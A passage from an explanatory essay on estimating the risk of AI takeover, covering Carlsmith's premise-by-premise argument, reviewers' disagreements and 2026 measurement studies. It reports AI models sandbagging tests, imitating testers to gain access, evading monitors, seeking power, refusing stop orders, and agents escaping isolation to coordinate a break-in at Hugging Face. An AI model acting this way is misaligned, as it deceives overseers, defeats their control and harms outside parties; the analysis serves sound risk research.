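In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six premises, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried about how soon capable systems would arrive or about how well people would control them.

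### Reasons behind the figures

Carlsmith based the 65% for possibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he worked for. He defended the figure only briefly, and there are now five more years of evidence to consider.

Carlsmith gives the incentives premise 80% because planning and a good understanding of the world seem necessary, or at least very helpful, for jobs such as running an experiment or selling a product. Training might also produce these properties without anyone asking for them, and he counts that as an incentive too. Similarly, if flammable wood is the only material for tables, people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones. The remaining 20% mostly covers scenarios where collections of specialised programs do the work and don't add up to an APS system.

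He is less confident about alignment difficulty. He expects it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power, whatever its circumstances. But the premise covers only the circumstances a system will actually meet, and training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot there. Ordinary testing should also expose many problems before release, and developers have reason to fear lawsuits and regulators. However, a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is, or a company might release a system it distrusts because a competitor is about to do the same. He gives the premise a probability of 40%.

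If such systems are both hard to avoid and tempting to use, Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that they will cause failures that do a trillion dollars of damage. He goes no higher because that is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes of that size. He also expects smaller failures to have alerted people by then. Damage on that scale would still be far short of the end of human control, but a world that had let things go so far would be in a dire position, so he gives disempowerment a 40% chance if such failures happen. He gives a 95% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but says that he hasn't thought about it very much.

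### How well the premises fit the four claims

The possibility premise is closest to capability, but its 65% is not the chance that an AI will be able to take over. The premise is only that people could build an APS system, and such a system need not be powerful enough to take over. The later figures in the table don't give that chance either, because they combine what the systems can do with how people respond.

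The premise about incentives concerns what people want. A company may badly want an AI to run its warehouses even if the AI would never seek anything beyond that job. The premise bears on opportunity indirectly, because people who want a system's services will deploy it and give it the access it needs.

The third premise is the hardest to classify. Carlsmith calls a system practically PS-misaligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways on some input it will in fact receive. This depends on the system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances together. For example, an AI that handles a bank's payments might have the goal of moving money to its own account, but never try while an accountant can cancel every transfer. If the bank dismisses the accountant, it tries. Its goals are the same either way, but it is practically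 PS-misaligned only if the bank will in fact dismiss the accountant.

The 40% is therefore not the chance that AI systems will have bad goals. Developers could make the premise false by improving a system's goals, limiting its skills or watching it more closely. It could be false even if alignment were very hard, as long as misaligned systems were so obviously unsafe that nobody wanted to deploy them.

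Carlsmith's fourth premise, on power-seeking, also involves more than motive. It requires a trillion dollars of damage, and no system can do that much without some skill and some access. A thousand attempts that people stopped immediately would leave the premise false. Carlsmith gives opportunity no premise of its own, but it comes up again in the fifth, which is partly about whether people can still correct the systems.

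This makes it easy to count the same safeguard several times. Suppose a forecaster expects excellent monitoring and halves her figure for alignment difficulty because of it. She then halves her figures for power-seeking and disempowerment for the same reason, and her total falls to an eighth. But she should estimate the fourth premise assuming that the third is true, which is already evidence that the monitoring wasn't good enough. She may still have reason to lower the later figures, since monitoring that fails to discourage an attempt may help people stop it, but she can't assume it will be as good as she first expected.

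Someone who only wants the chance of disempowerment should stop at the fifth premise, with 5.4%.

### Where the reviewers part

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own figures. The reviewers who answered premise by premise included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace; Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda, who have all worked on AI risk; and an anonymous software engineer. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The superforecasters' row gives their median answers from May 2023. The totals in the last column are the reviewers' own, and they didn't have to get them by multiplying their answers for each premise.

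| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
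| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

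The estimates are closest on incentives, where all but Thorstad's are between 50% and 90%. Where they differ on the other premises depends on whose estimates are compared. The product of Kokotajlo's figures is about 108 times the product of Garfinkel's. Their figures for alignment difficulty differ by a factor of 5, those for disempowerment by about 3 and those for possibility by about 2.6. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, while Kokotajlo expected alignment to be hard and thought there were many ways for the world to miss or mishandle early warnings.

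Thorstad's overall estimate is about one in five million, mainly because he assigns tiny probabilities to alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each, his estimate would have been about 0.7%.

Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be possible by 2070. The engineer thought they almost certainly would be, but expected people to learn from early failures and prevent a very damaging one. If an APS system became available tomorrow and neither man changed his other figures, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% (for disempowerment, since he gave no figure for catastrophe), while the engineer's would rise only to 2.5%.

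The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that the first three are all true, twice his figure, and a 0.5% chance that the last three are true given the first three, about a fiftieth of his. They accepted much of the case that people will build dangerous systems, but thought it very unlikely that those systems would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith later wrote that he had moved only somewhat towards their view, partly because he hadn't found their written arguments persuasive.

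Some of the gap comes from disagreement about ethics. The superforecasters put the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe at only 40%. Aschenbrenner put it at 50%, because he thought the systems' values might be only subtly wrong or even better than human ones. Tarsney thought that if AI systems did disempower people, perhaps people ought to have given them the power anyway.

In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that he had assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, close to Carlsmith's total. He then decided that his figure for power-seeking had been too low and moved to about 4%. He still differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more hopeful about remedies.

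Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, so none of this is a survey of expert opinion. Carlsmith also warns that the people he most often discusses these questions with are heavily selected for worrying about them.

### Why Soares's total is so much higher

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest total. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

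| Premise in the short version | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people are tempted to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| The misaligned ones will disempower people on a scale that is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | About 5% | About 77% |

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low. Most of his hope lay in AI taking longer to arrive than he expected, and he would have given much better odds if it came after 2070. The date in the first premise therefore affects the later ones, since more time might let people learn how to align the systems.

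Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly a system could become able to defeat everyone. Soares thinks the main obstacle is the quality of the system's thinking. He argues that a system that understood proteins well enough could design microscopic machines that kill people, then hire strangers online to do the laboratory work. A slightly worse design might be useless, so he expects this ability to appear suddenly. Carlsmith finds this plausible in some cases but notes that abilities can also improve gradually. Aeroplanes, for example, flew a few hundred feet before they crossed the Atlantic. He also finds takeover harder to imagine without such exotic technology or nearly unlimited hacking skill.

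Soares thinks that for disaster to follow, alignment only has to be difficult enough that nobody solves it between the day a team first builds a sufficiently capable system and the day somebody deploys one. He expects confusion and bad decisions in that period. In one of his examples, developers who find their AI drawing up plans to kill everyone retrain it until the plans no longer appear. Carlsmith expects such a blatant case to cause much more alarm, though he is less sure about subtler ones. He also expects researchers to learn what the real problems are from years of work with weaker systems.

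Researchers could test some of these points before a takeover. Soares's view would look less likely if weaker systems gave them years of useful evidence about alignment, and more likely if capability jumped and laboratories covered up the symptoms of misalignment.

### How the ingredients affect one another

Soares's figures are high partly because he thinks the same conditions make several steps likely at once. Capability, opportunity and motive are also directly connected in this way.

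Greater capability tends to increase both opportunity and motive. A better hacker can find openings that nobody meant to leave. Greater skill can also make an attempt worthwhile even if the system's goals stay the same, as in the earlier hypothetical calculation. More capable systems are more profitable to deploy, and Carlsmith expects that if incautious companies deployed them despite the danger, more careful companies would feel pressure to follow.

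A system's motive can distort measurements of its capability, since it may hold back on a test. A system that wanted access to a company's network might fail a hacking test on purpose, and its developers might then give it the opportunity it wanted.

Apparent good behaviour can also get a system more access. Suppose developers test 100 systems, 20 of which are bad, meaning they would misuse wide access. The test wrongly fails 4 of the 80 good ones. If it catches 16 of the 20 bad ones, then 80 systems get access, and 4 of them, or 5%, are bad. But if the bad systems can tell what the testers want and imitate it, perhaps only 1 of the 20 fails. Then 95 systems get access, and 19 of them, or 20%, are bad, the same share as before testing.

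How well a system can pretend depends on its capability. Carlsmith suggests that understanding how useful power would be is closely related to understanding how to avoid getting caught. If so, there might be little or no time when systems want power but are too naive to hide it.

Some of the connections reduce the danger. Wallace suspected that people will have to understand AI goals and motivations to build APS systems. If so, by the time capable systems exist, people would probably also know more about aligning them. Early failures might also lead to strict laws that deny later, more capable systems the same opportunities.

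Two premises can also be connected because the arguments for them share an assumption. Thorstad notes that leading arguments for both alignment difficulty and power-seeking rely on instrumental convergence. Someone who comes to doubt instrumental convergence should therefore lower their probabilities for both premises, and anyone who accepts alignment difficulty because of it should already be fairly confident about power-seeking.

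### A worked example of dependence

Invented numbers show how much these connections can matter. Suppose that capability, opportunity and motive each have a 50% chance of being present, and that a takeover needs all three. If they are independent, the chance of having all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

Now suppose there are two kinds of world, equally likely, and nobody knows which kind this is. In a careless world, companies race to build powerful systems, train them badly and connect them to everything, so each ingredient has a 90% chance. In a careful world each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two, each ingredient still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all three is now

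0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 0.365, or 36.5%.

That is almost three times as high. The ingredients tend to occur together because carelessness makes all of them likely.

Multiplying still works if each step takes account of the earlier ones. Capability has a 50% chance. If capability is present, the world is probably a careless one, with a chance of 90%, so the chance of opportunity rises to

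0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If both are present, the chance of a careless world is almost 99%, and the chance of motive rises to about 89%. The three steps then give

0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365.

A forecaster who assigns 50% to each of three premises is right about each one taken alone, but she should lower her estimate of how likely the world is to be careful once she assumes that two things have gone wrong.

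Dependence can also make the true figure lower. Suppose people notice when a system becomes capable and restrict it, so that opportunity has a 20% chance if capability is present and an 80% chance if it isn't. Opportunity still has a 50% chance overall. If motive has a 50% chance regardless of the other two, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, compared with 12.5% if the three were independent.

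### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, thinks people make this kind of mistake so often that they should avoid multiplying stages altogether. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. The remaining two, at 50% each, would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

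Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple stage fallacy and finds three faults in it. People don't fully condition each probability on the earlier stages, often because it is hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if those stages happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also dislike giving any stage a very high probability, so adding stages lowers the final probability. For example, if a forecaster never goes above 80%, a 6-stage argument can reach at most 26% and a 12-stage argument at most 7%, even if every stage is nearly certain.

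Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's success doesn't by itself show that Silver's 2% was a bad estimate. Yudkowsky concedes that a low figure might have been reasonable at the start. The 74% is more informative because it suggests that Trump's early victories were evidence about his later chances, just as the presence of capability was evidence of a careless world.

Yudkowsky also criticised the writer Jeff Kaufman for multiplying many probabilities to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had included only one route because he thought it far more likely than the others. He wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism, arguing that if every early stage of cryonics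 went well, this might be because it had become a large and successful industry, which would make the later stages more likely to go well too. It is hard to allow for such possibilities at each of some thirty steps.

Other commenters thought the name was misleading because it suggests that dividing a question into stages is inherently wrong. One recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the technique all the time. This is a good reason not to dismiss every estimate made by multiplying probabilities, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for AI takeover, because those forecasters could check their answers against events and learn from their errors.

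The reviews of Carlsmith's report may show this problem. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he said he worried about the multiple stage fallacy. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Their case is less clear, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products even if every member reasons perfectly.

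### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith lists these objections himself. His main reply is that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who forecasts disempowerment directly, for example, may forget that people could still correct the systems after a trillion dollars of damage. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

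As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument in several forms. In the three-premise version he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original answer. In two others he estimated the chance that each thing would not go wrong, in case the wording had affected his judgement. These imply about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

These agreements are weak evidence that the original figure was right, because Carlsmith tried to keep his numbers consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would take people who had seen neither version and give six questions to one group and three to another. If the six-question group consistently arrived at a lower overall probability, the number of questions would be affecting the result.

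The number of stages can't explain why Carlsmith and Soares disagree, though, because they reach 5% and 77% with the same three premises. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says he gives more weight to comparatively good possibilities on many separate questions, such as how hard alignment is, how fast AI improves and how competently people respond. Soares is above 90% on many of the premises where Carlsmith has serious doubts, and together those doubts make Carlsmith's estimate much lower.

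Both positions are consistent. Carlsmith's doubts about the premises may be well founded, in which case the product of his probabilities should be low. The doubts may also share a cause, such as a general confidence in institutions. If that confidence were misplaced, several of the doubts would disappear together, and his conditional probabilities for the later premises ought to allow for this.

### Why the product is a lower bound

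Carlsmith accepts Yudkowsky's point that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if some of the premises are false. So even if every figure were exactly right, 5.1% would be a lower bound on the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody found it attractive to deploy. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might also seek power.

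He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases, but he calls this adjustment especially unprincipled. Even then, the total leaves out existential disasters that don't involve AI power-seeking, such as a dictator's use of obedient AI. His estimate is a lower bound only in that it omits some routes to disaster. If his figures for the premises are too high, the true chance could still be below 5.1%.

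*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because all six conditions have to hold for the catastrophe to occur. It contrasts this with a disjunctive model by Soares, in which any one of several conditions can cause it. A disjunctive model can give a high risk even when each condition is unlikely. If survival requires four independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance, all four go right only 41% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 59%.

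A disjunctive model can mislead in the opposite direction. A forecaster who lists 20 independent routes to catastrophe and is unwilling to give any of them less than 5% will arrive at

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%,

even if most of the routes are nearly impossible. If the routes overlap or share causes, treating them as independent can exaggerate the total further.

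## How safety assessments measure the ingredients separately

Carlsmith and his reviewers relied mostly on judgement to assign numbers to capability, motive and outcome. Researchers have since begun to measure some of these ingredients in existing AI systems, and the main official schemes call for separate evidence on each.

### The official schemes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would allow a severe loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so. These correspond closely to capability, motive and opportunity, except that a propensity is a pattern of behaviour, so an assessor can count how often a system disobeys without knowing why.

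The report, published in February 2026, lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion and a system's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. It found that AI systems at the time showed early signs of these capabilities but could not combine them reliably over long periods in the real world. A harmful propensity can come from misalignment or from a person who tells the system to undermine human control. The deployment environment covers the system's setting, access and permissions, much as in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

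Loss of control is one of the four systemic risks to be assessed under the European Union's code of practice (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) cites the code and a Californian law among the texts that call for tests of propensities as well as capabilities.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also separates capabilities from propensities, which it describes as how often and why AI systems use their capabilities to undermine control (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The reason matters as well as the frequency because it affects which remedy is likely to work. Two systems might each ignore an order to stop one time in fifty, one because it misreads the order and the other because it has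 learned that stopping lowers its score. Clearer instructions might fix the first system, but the second would probably need retraining.

The Consensus also covers ways humans could lose control of AI even if it has no hidden motive. People might deliberately release highly independent agents, and some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. AI systems might also gradually gain economic and political influence. Bengio and colleagues say assessing these risks is much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

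### Thresholds that depend on capability alone

AI companies use risk thresholds to decide when a system needs more safeguards, and a threshold can depend on capability alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a threshold that a system crosses if it is able to give malicious users substantial help with cyberattacks, regardless of how it tends to behave. When the *Playbook* appeared, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research also depended only on what a system could do.

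This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who uses the system supplies the motive. It also helps with takeover risk, since a company that acts on capability doesn't have to be right about the system's goals. According to the Consensus, developers who recently classed their models as a "high" risk for cyber and biological misuse added safeguards in response. A capability prompted these safeguards, which limited what users could do with it.

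A capability threshold treats two equally skilled systems alike, no matter how differently they behave. It can also miss a moderately skilled system that has wide access and often misuses it. The threshold is also hard to set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that capabilities may interact in ways that researchers don't yet understand, so a system could become dangerous through a combination of skills that each look harmless.

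### A score built from three factors

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to combine the ingredients into one number. The team, led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, drew on theories of crime that explain harmful conduct by motivation, ability and weak control acting together. They note that METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the AI company Anthropic also frame such risks around means, motive and opportunity.

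They tested 13 language models on 29 tasks. The tasks measure 13 aspects of behaviour, which belong to three factors:

- **Misaligned motive:** curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
- **Harm-enabling capability:** working without supervision, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
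- **Monitoring evasion:** awareness of its own situation, hiding its abilities, deception, persuasion, and sabotage of oversight.

To test self-preservation, for example, they found dilemmas that a model answered the same way every time, then attached a threat to the model's survival to its usual answer and counted how often it switched. They scored each aspect from 0 to 1 and averaged the aspects to get a score for each factor. The overall score is the product

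score = motive × capability × evasion.

A model with 0.5 on every factor would score 0.125, and the tested models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, so 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of losing control.

To test whether the score predicts anything, the team wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 simulated cases. In one scenario, an agent on a shared computer is short of memory and could shut down another agent's program to free some. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, acted as the monitor. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the monitor missed it.

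The overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with a model's average failure rate, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. When the team paired each model with each scenario and used only the aspects relevant to that scenario, the correlation was 0.57. Squaring these figures shows that a straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation across models and 32% across models and scenarios. The score is therefore better at showing which models fail more often overall than where a particular model will fail.

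It helps to measure the factors separately because models can be similar on one and differ on another. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often, so a threshold based only on harm-enabling capability would not have separated them. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap in failures to a difference in monitoring evasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but much less inclined than Gemini 3 Pro to act against its monitor.

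Monitoring evasion concerns a model's ability and tendency to evade oversight, whereas opportunity, the third factor in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, concerns the model's environment. Huang and colleagues gave every model the same monitor and simulated surroundings in a given scenario. Their score can therefore compare models in fixed circumstances, but it can't show how the danger changes if a company gives one of them access to its payment system.

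| Scheme | Capability | Motive or propensity | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Seven capabilities, including deception and self-copying | Propensity to use them harmfully, from misalignment or on someone's orders | Importance of the setting, access and permissions |
| Singapore Consensus | Capabilities that could undermine control | How often and why systems use them | Separate advice on agents, such as giving them the least access they need |
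| Capability threshold | A dangerous skill | Not considered | Not part of the trigger, but safeguards may follow |
| Huang and colleagues | Harm-enabling capability and part of monitoring evasion | Misaligned motive and part of monitoring evasion | Fixed for each scenario |

### How much the correlation shows

With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95 if they were chosen at random. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and are likely to resemble one another.

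A more serious problem is that the score and the failures overlap by definition. The team built each scenario around one aspect of each factor, and a run counted as a failure only if the agent escaped the monitor's notice. Some of the tests behind the score also measure how often models do this. If models behave much the same way in short tests as in longer simulations, the score and the failures should correlate fairly strongly. That is useful to know, since short tests are cheaper, but it doesn't show that these three factors are the ones that would matter in a real loss of control.

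Some of the scenarios also give the agent its motive. In one, the agent's instructions include keeping a secret copy of dangerous software, and in another they describe safety constraints as reducing capability. An agent that complies may simply be obedient. That obedience is still dangerous, but it needs a different remedy from power-seeking that goes against instructions.

The motive scores are hard to interpret too. All ten motive tests use questions and answers, so they record which action a model chooses in a written answer. Some of the tests have little to do with power. For example, a model gets a higher score for curiosity if it asks users to clarify ambiguous questions, which is often what a good assistant should do. Across the models, the highest motive scores were for sycophancy and for favouring AI over people, but a model can flatter users without seeking power. The overall motive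 score is an average of five aspects, so a model that never seeks power can still score high.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the factors leaves out how they interact. As with Carlsmith's premises, when ingredients tend to occur together, the combined danger can be much greater than an estimate based on their separate averages. A stricter test of their formula would compare the product with a simple sum, and with each factor on its own, on scenarios written by people who had not seen the list of aspects.

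The team got better evidence by changing one factor and keeping the scenarios the same. Training Qwen3.5-27B against the three motive aspects on which it scored worst reduced its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Training it against all five aspects reduced failures by the same amount but did more damage to its general abilities. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion the original model was best at reduced failures only to 30%, and combining this with the three-aspect training reduced them to 22%.

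This suggests that measuring the ingredients separately can help developers decide what to fix, although the experiment used only one model and the same disputed definition of failure. The team didn't try to change the model's capabilities because current methods can't remove dangerous skills without making a model much less useful.

### Power-seeking in routine computer work

Azarm and colleagues tested seven AI models' propensity to seek power by making each one the administrator of an isolated Linux machine and giving it ordinary jobs, such as setting up a server or creating user accounts. They define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For example, a model that has to create an account for an auditor might also give itself rights it doesn't need.

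The model's power-seeking score did not depend on whether it completed the job. This was meant to keep capability out of the measurement, so that a less capable model wouldn't look safe merely because it failed.

Each run consisted of ten tasks in a row. In some runs, the instructions warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In others they said that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and the remaining runs had both messages or neither. With ten runs of each version for each model, this made

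7 models × 4 versions × 10 runs × 10 tasks = 2,800 tasks.

An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of them, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the 51. After this correction, rates ranged across models from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.03% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.54% for GPT-5.2.

The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 tasks (1%) when the model received only the threat and 14 (2%) when it received neither message. This difference is too small to show that threats make models behave better.

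Even the confirmed cases don't all show a motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for about 22 of the 40 (5.56% of 400 tasks). It could see the names of later tasks in its instructions and often started on them before being asked. Azarm and colleagues think that much of what looked like power-seeking in this model was confusion. Opus 4.6 sometimes returned to tasks it had failed to avoid termination, but it openly stated what it was doing.

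Capability also affected the results despite the attempt to exclude it. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate of power-seeking partly because it gave up on difficult tasks after four or five steps, and it never completed more than 43% of its tasks. Across all models, the rate rose from 1% on tasks that took five steps or fewer to 8.7% on those that took 16 to 20. Gemini's confusion may again explain some of that increase, but the increase is still a reason not to assume that a low rate on easy tasks will hold on hard ones.

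During some tasks, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert with the correct verification code and an instruction to abandon its work. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Opus's stated reason was that the alert had arrived as a user's message and might be a trick. The team recorded such refusals as resistance to a change of goal, separately from power-seeking, and the headline figure does not include them.

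The paper's definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, so a critic could reasonably count at least some of these refusals as power-seeking. But a cautious administrator should also question a suspicious order to stop work, and the models said they refused because they doubted the order's authenticity. The refusals could come from prudence or from a wish to keep going. Repeating the test with an order whose source the models had no reason to doubt would help show which.

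The measured rate of power-seeking could also be too low if the judge missed subtle cases. Reviewers checked a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, agreed with it every time, and assumed that it was right about all 2,749. If it was wrong about only 1% of them, the total would rise from 40 cases to about 67. The judge flagged every run in which the team had explicitly told a model to seek power. This shows that it can recognise blatant power-seeking, but is little evidence that it can recognise subtler kinds.

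### The quality of the wider evidence

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. They drew eight relevant properties from published accounts of how AI might escape human control. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

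| Property | Assessments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting independently towards goals) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2, pointing in opposite directions | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6, of which 3 against | Weakly implausible |
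| Strategic deception | 7, of which 1 against | Weakly plausible |

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

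"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that the probability is low. Uuk and colleagues also apply it to loss of control as a whole, but only as a summary of the separate properties, because no tested model explains how they would combine. They rated no property "highly plausible" because no study was good enough. Their label "speculative" can mean either that the studies were poor or that reasonable studies disagreed, and the difference matters to anyone deciding what to research next.

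The most common weakness was that results might not carry over to real use, and no study got the top rating on this point. In many experiments on deception, for example, researchers strongly prompted the model towards a goal that made deceiving people useful. A model that deceives under those conditions may not do so in an office. Tests can also understate a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

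Some of this weakness may be permanent, because the most realistic test of whether a system would copy itself across the internet is to let it try, and responsible researchers won't do that. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of strong evidence may reflect a limit on safe research. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking demonstrations, yet the evidence still reached only "weakly plausible".

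The review concentrates on capabilities because there is less research on propensities, but its list includes both. Persuasion is a capability, while self-preservation is more like a propensity, since a system could be able to resist shutdown and never do so. Uuk and colleagues admit that the two are sometimes hard to separate.

Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness seems to conflict with more recent work. Huang and colleagues gave their 13 models an average score of 0.71 for it, one of the clearest abilities they found. The difference is partly because the earlier review covers older models, and partly because a model may recognise a well-known test it has memorised, which isn't the same as understanding its own situation. Uuk and colleagues found that more generous scoring could change their verdict to "weakly plausible", while stricter scoring would make it "highly implausible".

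This dispute matters for measuring motive, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Bengio and colleagues report that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often during Apollo Research's evaluations that Apollo concluded the results could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test run by OpenAI broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

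METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

A successful break-in is stronger evidence of capability than a good test score, because the agents overcame a real company's defences. It also shows what many agents can do together. But hacking is only part of what a takeover would require, and the attack does not show that the agents could have kept control of the systems they entered once people tried to remove them.

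The agents also had an opportunity that OpenAI had not meant to give them, because the isolation that was supposed to keep them from reaching other companies and one another failed. An assessor who looked only at their intended permissions would have concluded that they had no opportunity.

On motive, METR found that the agents seemed interested mainly in how the test was scored, and less in stealing the answers. As with Russell's coffee-fetching robot, a narrow goal was enough to produce a harmful action. The finding is much weaker evidence that the agents would have wanted lasting power, since an agent that wants to understand a scoring system may have no use for control once it understands the system.

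The number of agents involved also shows a limit of testing models one at a time. If 1,200 agents each did a single task and misbehaved at the average confirmed rate in *SysAdmin*, about 17 would seek power. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. Still, when about 700 agents join the same attack, they are probably not deciding independently. They may have influenced one another, or the test may have led them all to act the same way.

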